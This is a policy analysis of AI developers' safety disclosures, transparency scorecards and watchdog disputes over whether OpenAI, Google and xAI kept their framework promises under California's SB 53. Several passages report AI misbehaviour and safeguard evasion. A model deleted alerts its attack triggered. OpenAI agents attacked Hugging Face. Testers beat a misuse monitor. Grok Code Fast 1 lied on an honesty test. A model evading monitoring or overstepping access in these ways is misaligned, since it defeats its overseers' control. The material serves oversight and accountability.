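Google let the public use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August. In the meantime, customers were using the models, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had run dangerous-capability tests without publishing the results or had never run them.

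Under SB 53, the report is now due by deployment. But deployment doesn't include making a model available primarily for development or evaluation, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. A company could argue that an "experimental" release falls under this exception. The argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for ordinary work, as they could with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it might hold for a limited trial.

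Google DeepMind's recent practice is better in at least one respect. It is among the companies that now report how new frontier models score on tests of AI research and software engineering, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

### Models at work inside the company

An unreleased model can affect the outside world if a company uses it to write code, produce training data or test other models. If it is misaligned or someone has tampered with it, it could plant flaws in the next model. Large developers send California confidential summaries that cover these risks, but SB 53 doesn't specify what the summaries should contain.

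Charnock and colleagues propose a list. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting on a model by selling it.

| Category | What to disclose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to released ones; scores on tests of AI research; its share of the computing power used to run models internally; any large lead over public models | Reveals strategy and may speed up a race |
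| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment | Could help attackers, or the model itself, find weaknesses |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; rules for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its rules | Could embarrass the company, or give a rival with similar faults an excuse |

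Because answering everything would be costly, they suggest starting with four items:

- the behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses;
- the model's lead over public models;
- the safeguards in place;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

That last figure would be especially useful. If it fell from 95 percent in one report to 60 percent in the next, readers who knew nothing else about the work would still know that people were checking less of it.

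Companies already disclose some details of their tests. Anthropic, for example, reported that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before widespread internal use, so outsiders can argue about whether that was enough.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The fixed interval matters because each company would decide for itself what counts as significant. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, since a company may go months without releasing anything. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details. Companies could write the public version by redacting the quarterly summaries they already have to send California, which should keep the extra cost low.

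Their confidence that companies have little reason to mislead is less convincing. They argue that published frameworks give regulators a written record to use if a claim later proves false. But they accept that outsiders can't confirm much without access to the models and the systems around them. A company that overstated how much code its experts reviewed might never be caught unless an employee reported it or an outside investigator gained access.

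### What a company may leave out

Some details should stay private. A full set of questions about making weapons could help someone make one, and others could learn from a description of a successful attack on a filter how to repeat it. Publishing a whole test also lets later models train on the answers, which makes their scores meaningless. ISED notes that holding back a few questions may not be enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, such as how they divide their computing power between projects.

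Usually a company can withhold the dangerous part and still publish something useful. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated plans. One partly blacked-out example would have shown them which. For sensitive datasets, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators created and checked the questions, possibly with invented examples. A company that doesn't want to reveal how much computing power it uses internally could publish an index that shows only the change since the last report.

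SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to Nelson Mullins, they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. Keeping the originals helps mainly investigators who can demand them, and it makes inventing a reason for a redaction riskier for a company. But a developer might argue that "redacted for security" is a sufficient description, which would tell readers almost nothing.

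Under STREAM, a company that leaves out a sensitive detail loses no marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. A confidential filing with the state is weaker evidence for the public, because an official may have received the document without reading it closely or agreeing with it.

### Telling a justified redaction from an evasive one

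Readers can't see what is behind a redaction, but they can ask four questions about it:

1. Does the report show where something is missing, and roughly how much?
2. What specific harm would publishing it cause?
3. Has the company published as much of the surrounding information as it safely could?
4. Has a named outsider seen the original and said whether it supports the company's conclusion?

A justified redaction should pass the first three. The fourth matters most when the company's conclusion depends on the hidden material.

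One of STREAM's invented examples removes four steps of a laboratory protocol, gives their length as about 600 words, and leaves the test question readable. The example easily passes the first three questions. Readers can see how hard the task was, and only someone who wanted to carry out the protocol would need the missing steps.

Suppose a company says its filter withstood an attack but withholds the number of attempts "for security". Knowing the method of attack might help a criminal, but knowing that there were 20 attempts wouldn't. The redaction fails the second question, and it hides the figure readers need to judge the claim. The same is true of withholding the number of experts in a human comparison or the date of a test.

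Disclosure is harder when a result is both embarrassing to the company and dangerous to publish. If testers get through a filter on 30 of 100 attempts, publishing the method before the company has fixed the flaw could do harm, and even the success rate might encourage attackers. The company could reasonably withhold both for a few weeks, as long as it says so, gives the results to an outside body, and sets a date for publishing the rate. If it releases the model in the meantime and says only that its safeguards are "robust", withholding the results is misleading.

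Anthropic's redactions to METR's November investigation do well on the fourth question, since METR had seen the internal data and published its own conclusion. Most readers of a model report have no such assurance. If a company withholds the number of attempts without a good reason, readers should assume that the testers made few, just as buyers in Milgrom's persuasion game assume the worst about missing data.

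## Scoring developers against common criteria

Few people have time to check every redaction and missing figure in one model report, let alone in the reports of a dozen companies. Some academics and watchdogs read the reports and give each developer a score. Journalists and investors can compare these scores quickly, but they need to know what the raters counted to understand what the scores mean.

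Three sets of scores cover most frontier developers. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on how much they told the public about their main model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on their overall safety practice in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, also a non-profit, rates only the quality of companies' written safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

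| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Openness | Overall safety practice | Quality of the written framework |
| Date | December 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 |
| Companies | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Indicators | 100, worth one point each | 37, in six areas | 65, weighted, in four areas |
| Raters | Two researchers for every score | Seven outside experts | One researcher for each score, with two others checking |
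| Highest score | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Midjourney and xAI, 14 | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% |

SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the 2026 rewrite. It updated its public ratings in July 2026, so some of these figures have probably changed.

### From documents to a score

Raters begin by choosing indicators, the things they will look for. Wan and colleagues use 34 indicators on the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company deals with the results. Only ten of these 100 indicators come under the headings of risks and mitigations.

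The Future of Life Institute scores developers in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which means plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have had decades of practice, so SaferAI accepts that AI companies can't yet meet all the criteria.

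Evaluators then decide what earns credit. In the first two editions of the Transparency Index, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Companies now have to list the abilities they specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. SaferAI marks each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent and scores "we will" higher than "we may consider". The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a general standard for each grade but lets them decide which indicators matter most.

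The raters then gather evidence. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish so much other material that they might get credit for volume alone. The Future of Life Institute reads system cards, research papers and news reports, adds the results of safety benchmarks, and sends each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves against the 100 indicators, and seven did. For six others, the team searched public sources with an AI agent's help. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers still had to check everything.

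Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores. On average, they corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The exchange catches mistakes, but it also favours companies that put more effort into it, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

Using more than one rater helps show whether the criteria are clear. Two members of the Transparency Index team independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent and discussed the other 138 until they reached consensus. Another team using the same rules would therefore probably get similar scores, though agreement doesn't show that the rules measure what matters. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed the results. This is a weaker check, because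 a reviewer who has seen a score may be inclined to accept it.

Finally, the raters combine the scores and publish them. SaferAI published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers. It averages the reviewers' grades in each area but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's average.

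### What the scores show

The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse, but their changes to the index make this hard to judge. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made several others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, while the other nine companies averaged about 49.

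Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The 2025 results resemble what Wang and colleagues found for the White House commitments. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only three reported how well their safeguards worked.

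The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. That fits Grossman's theory that sellers disclose what their buyers care about.

Anthropic scored 2.66 on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The top three had ranked in the same order a year earlier. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

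The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development, and Axios based a headline on that criticism, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a B− in July 2026, five months after the company dropped its pledge. The reviewers may have thought that other improvements outweighed the loss of the pledge, or the panel's one new member may have been more generous. Readers can't find out because the individual grades are confidential.

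The median score SaferAI gave was 18 percent, and no company reached 50 percent in any of the four areas. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

### Google in second, third and fourth place

All three sets of scores cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Among these five, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last every time. Google ranks second for openness, third for overall safety practice and fourth for its framework. On the full Transparency Index, Anthropic ranks fourth, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which the other two raters don't cover.

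Google outscored OpenAI on openness, 41 points to 35, partly because of points for its training data sources and release process. On the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, OpenAI got seven points and Google three. A reader who cares mainly about severe risks would therefore rank OpenAI above Google.

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded OpenAI higher than Google DeepMind on framework, governance and existential safety, and gave the two companies the same grades in the other three areas.

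SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Meta described specific threat scenarios and made more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI gives no credit for safety research or system cards, which other raters count. A one-point gap means little because a rater often has to choose between 25 and 50 percent for the same passage.

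SaferAI's score is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what Google has promised. The AI Safety Index is better for judging how careful the company is, though its grade depends more on the reviewers' opinions.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a rater scores two companies in three areas. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Testing | Safeguards | Governance | Total with equal weights | Total if safeguards count double |
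|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 57.5 |
| Company B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

Company A beats Company B by about three points if testing, safeguards and governance are weighted equally, but Company B wins by five if safeguards count double. Equal weights are reasonable if nobody knows which area matters most, but so is doubling safeguards, because they reduce dangers that tests only reveal. If testing and governance share the remaining weight equally, Company B leads once safeguards count for more than 40 percent of the total.

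SaferAI's ranking of developers depends partly on how it weights its four areas, each of which counts for a quarter of the total. If risk treatment, which covers safeguards, counted for 40 percent and the others for 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta by 21.8 to 21.0.

Giving every indicator one point is also a choice about how to weight them. On the Transparency Index, a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used to train a model as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Writer came second overall with 72 points but got only four of the ten points for risks and mitigations, while Anthropic got seven of those points and 46 overall.

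All three raters publish scores for each area, so readers can apply their own weights, though doing so won't reverse every ranking. For example, no weighting of SaferAI's four areas could put xAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic scored at least as high in each.

### Objections to the scores

A company can get a good score from SaferAI for its paperwork. It can earn credit for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it picks an auditor with too little expertise. SaferAI also assumes that companies will keep their promises, even though xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results. SaferAI acknowledges these limits but argues that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate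 risk management. This is a fair defence of the low scores, but it doesn't give readers a reason to trust high scores.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to assessing what developers actually do by looking at how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies respond to incidents. But it can't verify most of what companies claim about themselves, and it has to assume their official reports are true.

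Companies that know the indicators can also tailor their disclosures to them. This does little harm when the indicator is a specific fact, such as carbon emissions, because readers still get the information even if the company published it only to gain a point. It matters more when the indicator is a promise, and SaferAI warns that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

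Raters can change the indicators to stay ahead, as Wan and colleagues did, but then they can't easily compare one year with the next. The Future of Life Institute instead kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added only two. So far, the largest developers don't seem to be trying very hard to rank at the top. All five Frontier Model Forum members on the Transparency Index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one.

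Another objection is that raters treat a lack of evidence as a lack of practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It therefore doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, and it lets them fill other gaps through the survey. The objection is weaker against the Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose. Even there, a company that doesn't have a figure can usually earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

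Raters in one country may also miss evidence from another. A Chinese speaker on the Transparency Index team did an extra search for documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by American and European publishing habits.

Developers can still avoid a score by declining to take part. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia did so in the 2025 Transparency Index and weren't scored. Anthropic and xAI didn't submit reports either, but the team scored them anyway because of their importance. Raters who want companies to stop withholding information would do better to score all major developers from public sources, whether or not they cooperate.

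Raters' opinions can also affect the score directly. One of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could publish everything it knows about its risks and still have good reasons not to sign. When the institute released its 2026 grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported.

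The institute replies that it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and that it leaves the grading to them. It accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. But the institute chooses the indicators and evidence as well as the reviewers, so its own views still affect the grades.

Money seems to have had less obvious effects. Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, according to The American Bazaar, yet his company xAI got an F. The other raters also have ties to companies they score. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, write its framework, which then came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had settled all the scores by then and he did no further work on the project.

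Both groups disclosed these ties. SaferAI also published its reasons for each of G42's marks. Sceptics can compare those reasons with the text of the framework, which protects against bias better than a rater's assurance of fairness.

### What companies have done in response

The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put reputational pressure on companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) similarly aimed to encourage developers to share more. The best evidence that scores can do this comes from the 2024 edition, which applied the same 100 indicators after companies had seen the first results.

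Wan and colleagues report that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for that edition, and that every company scored in both years disclosed something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half of their points from new disclosures. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

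The 2025 edition affected disclosure about the security of model weights, a subject closer to severe risk. At the end of 2024, most of the companies in Wang and colleagues' study had published nothing about how they protected their weights. A year later, eight of the 13 companies on the Transparency Index disclosed some of their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies cover different companies, so the figures don't show how many started disclosing, but they suggest that security is a weaker excuse for withholding this information than it seemed.

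These are all changes in what companies publish. Evidence that a company added a safeguard or delayed a model because of a score is much harder to find. Meta rose from sixth to fourth on the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law may explain more of the change than the index does.

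Companies can also respond by disclosing less. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the index began. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its energy use and emissions within a year of disclosing them. Companies don't have to repeat disclosures they made for a score, so these indexes may have a more lasting effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress.

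## Checking a model release against the developer's own promises

A company can earn a good score for its safety framework and then ignore the framework. To check whether a developer kept its promises for a particular model, someone has to look in the model report for evidence on each promise in the framework. Under SB 53, the findings can have legal consequences.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, does this kind of checking. In February 2025 it reported on how well 16 companies had kept their Seoul commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It now lists changes to companies' safety policies, and violations of them, on a website called Watchtower.

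### From a promise to a verdict

A thorough check has six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the framework in force on the day of the release.
2. List each promise in it, with the condition that triggers the promise.
3. Look in the model report for evidence that the condition occurred and that the company did what it promised.
4. Mark each promise kept, broken, unclear or unverifiable.
5. Ask the company for its answer.
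6. Publish the findings with the sources and the answer.

Companies can revise a framework at any time, so a watchdog needs the text that applied on the release date. ConductAtlas (2026) stored copies of OpenAI's web page about its Frontier Governance Framework from 2 and 4 September 2026, just before and after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Each copy has a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents, which anyone can use to confirm that the copy hasn't been edited since. The hashes differ, but the changes ConductAtlas listed were to links. OpenAI had replaced a link about the Hugging Face incident with one about Astra's safety. A watchdog that saw an alert about the change but didn't read the page could have accused OpenAI of rewriting its policy during a release. The framework itself is a separate PDF, which a watchdog should also save.

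The four marks need strict definitions. A promise is broken only if its condition occurred and the evidence shows that the company didn't do what it promised. A promise is unclear if the facts are public but people can reasonably disagree about what the company promised. A promise is unverifiable if it is clear but outsiders lack the evidence to check it. Better wording would fix an unclear promise, but only somebody with inside access can check an unverifiable one.

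A company's answers can change a watchdog's assessment of whether it kept its promises. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance". According to the Midas Project's account, reported by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

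Gallagher, the Midas Project's vice-president, suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, though the timing doesn't prove it. But the promise she quotes was to run evaluations, and Google says it ran them. Outsiders can't tell whether those evaluations were any good, so the fairest rating for the promise is "unverifiable". Without the follow-up question, the Midas Project would have had a stronger case for calling the promise broken.

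### What OpenAI owed for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with a High cybersecurity rating. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the company's promises for models with that rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, summarised them as security controls, safeguards against misuse when customers have access to the model, and "probably" safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

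Applied to those promises, the procedure gives roughly these results:

| Promise | Condition | Evidence in the system card | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards against misuse | High cyber capability and release to customers | Refusal training, monitoring, account bans, identity checks | Kept |
| Make those safeguards good enough | The same | Testers got past the monitor; OpenAI accepted the remaining risk | Unverifiable |
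| Protect the model from theft | High cyber capability | A general list of controls | Unverifiable |
| Add safeguards against misalignment | High cyber capability and large-scale internal use, and perhaps long-range autonomy | Monitoring that OpenAI did not consider adequate for this purpose | Unclear |

OpenAI kept the promise to add safeguards against misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars the company from releasing a High model without safeguards, and that one possible safeguard is a programme restricting advanced abilities to trusted users. OpenAI launched such a programme with the model. It also trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and set up a monitor in which one program picked out conversations about cybersecurity and another judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, warned that the company would send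 some risky requests to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. Users could notice that switch, so the system card isn't the only source of evidence.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. In one exercise, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the second stage of the monitor and found six methods that beat it on all six sample requests. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a single message that worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests with up to 200 tries. OpenAI argued that attackers would still face account monitoring and bans, and its internal Safety Advisory Group judged the remaining risk low enough. The group relied on a longer report, but the public saw only a summary of it.

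The system card lists access controls, monitoring and other measures against theft of the model weights, but gives no results that would let a reader judge them. The passage describes the weights as those "used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product, so OpenAI probably copied the text from an older document. That is careless, but it isn't evidence that the weights were unprotected.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

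In the system card itself, OpenAI anticipated the complaint about misalignment. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework but gave no date.

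The Midas Project instead read the framework as requiring safeguards for High cyber capability alone, once OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI had rated the model High but didn't appear to have the required safeguards. It also argued that even if autonomy mattered, OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked it, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

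OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations", meaning tests of related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded on X that he thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time. He had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

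### Which parts of the arguments hold

The Midas Project is right about the High rating. OpenAI gave it as a precaution, but also said that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and a precautionary High rating should trigger the same safeguards as any other.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but the system reviewed their activity after the fact, so it couldn't stop an action as it happened. OpenAI itself wrote that this protection would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal risks. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI could therefore hardly argue that it already had them.

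The framework's meaning is more open to argument. The LessWrong post, written ten months earlier, supports the Midas Project's reading, but it says "probably", which suggests the wording was already unclear before it suited OpenAI to say so. According to Gallagher, two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

The public could rely only on what OpenAI wrote, even if OpenAI knows best what it meant. If a company can settle such a dispute by explaining its intentions on release day, its published promises don't bind it much. OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. In its November 2025 report on an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it wrote that it expected models to reach High cyber capability "in the near future".

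OpenAI's claim about autonomy may be true, but the system card doesn't establish it. OpenAI acknowledged there that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, for which the passage gives no score. Other parts of the same card point towards more autonomy:

- In simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
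- In one scenario, it found a key that let it delete the alerts its attack had set off, until OpenAI closed the loophole.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis.

On the other hand, the model failed every challenge when Irregular, a security company, tested it on longer, multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project's point about the earlier model isn't conclusive either, because the most autonomous model in the world may still not be autonomous enough to be dangerous. OpenAI had never said what level of autonomy it considered dangerous.

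OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable test for that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied to large-scale internal use on either reading of the framework.

A company under commercial pressure has a reason to make the convenient assumption. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. There is no evidence that OpenAI's experts gave in to such pressure, but outsiders can't rule it out when the company decides both what to test and what the results mean.

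OpenAI's defence works only if it is right about both the wording and the model's autonomy. If a reader gives it a 40 percent chance of being right about the wording and an independent 70 percent chance of being right about autonomy, the chance that it is right about both is 28 percent. Other readers will choose different numbers, but the defence can't be more likely to hold than the less likely of its two parts.

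"Unclear" is therefore the right mark for the promise, though OpenAI seems more likely to have broken it than kept it. A court might want a clearer breach before fining a company. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no independent body could have settled the disagreement before the release.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The attack makes the safeguard look more important than it did in February, but it doesn't show how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. A fair check has to be based on what OpenAI had promised and knew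 at the time.

### GPT-5.6, Astra and a second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published another safety framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document that the company designates as its framework under SB 53, and it doubles as the public summary for the EU Code. Where the Preparedness Framework uses High and Critical levels, the newer document uses tiers from one to three. The two cover different risks:

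| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | Three tiers; tiers 2 and 3 closely resemble High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Three tiers; tier 2 closely resembles High |
| AI that improves itself | High and Critical levels | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control in general | No category | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory |
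| Harmful manipulation | No category | No tiers yet |

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer framework explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements.

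That reply works fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. The Dukakis Institute says this rating applies to models that can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The definition of Tier 3 uses almost the same words. A reader who knows both documents can work out the likely tier, although OpenAI could have stated it.

The reply doesn't work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The framework's self-improvement rating covers only part of the risk, because a model could be poor at AI research and still be good at evading its developer's monitoring.

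But the allegation has a problem too, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised to publish the tiers. It wrote that it would estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it would publish "details of these assessments" when it launched a model. It could give those details without naming a tier. The complaint about missing tiers fails altogether for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI had not defined any tiers for that risk.

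OpenAI's framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards and sets none for individual risk tiers, although Forlini reports that each tier has its own. A reader who knew Astra's tier therefore still couldn't look up which safeguards OpenAI had promised. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report, the Midas Project also argued that without a tier nobody could tell whether Astra's safeguards were the ones its risk level required, but this overestimates how precise the framework is.

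The tier would also help readers judge Astra's monitoring. Capital reports that Astra's documentation describes a system that watches for misaligned behaviour in real time. A model in tier 2 for loss of control can reliably evade detection, even when the company monitors its written reasoning. If Astra were in that tier, readers would have good reason to ask whether the system was enough.

A narrower allegation would be stronger. OpenAI wrote in May that it was already estimating the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it published details of such assessments at launch. The public summaries that SB 53 requires should also cover this risk. The watchdog could therefore ask where OpenAI had published the result for Astra. OpenAI could answer that the documentation's discussion of people's ability to control the model was the summary. "Unclear" is again the fairest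 mark, but to answer this allegation OpenAI would have to point to a specific passage.

The two frameworks also make the February complaint harder to bring again. The promise about misalignment safeguards was in the Preparedness Framework, while the document OpenAI now designates for SB 53 contains only the general promise of appropriate mitigations. OpenAI says the newer document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. The company could argue that the older promises are voluntary. The state could reply that the law's ban on misleading statements covers both frameworks, and that OpenAI itself wrote that they "together describe OpenAI's practices".

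Anthropic's two policies raise the same problem, as Gallagher points out. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a separate voluntary framework, since they may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But readers need to know which promises the company considers binding. OpenAI could largely solve this by printing the ratings under both frameworks side by side in each system card and marking any it hadn't assessed.

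### Mistakes a watchdog can make

Even a simple numerical promise can be hard to check. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. To mark the promise broken, a watchdog would need to confirm that the framework in force at the time of the release had no exception for coding models. If it had none, xAI's argument fails, because a company can't add an exception after seeing the score.

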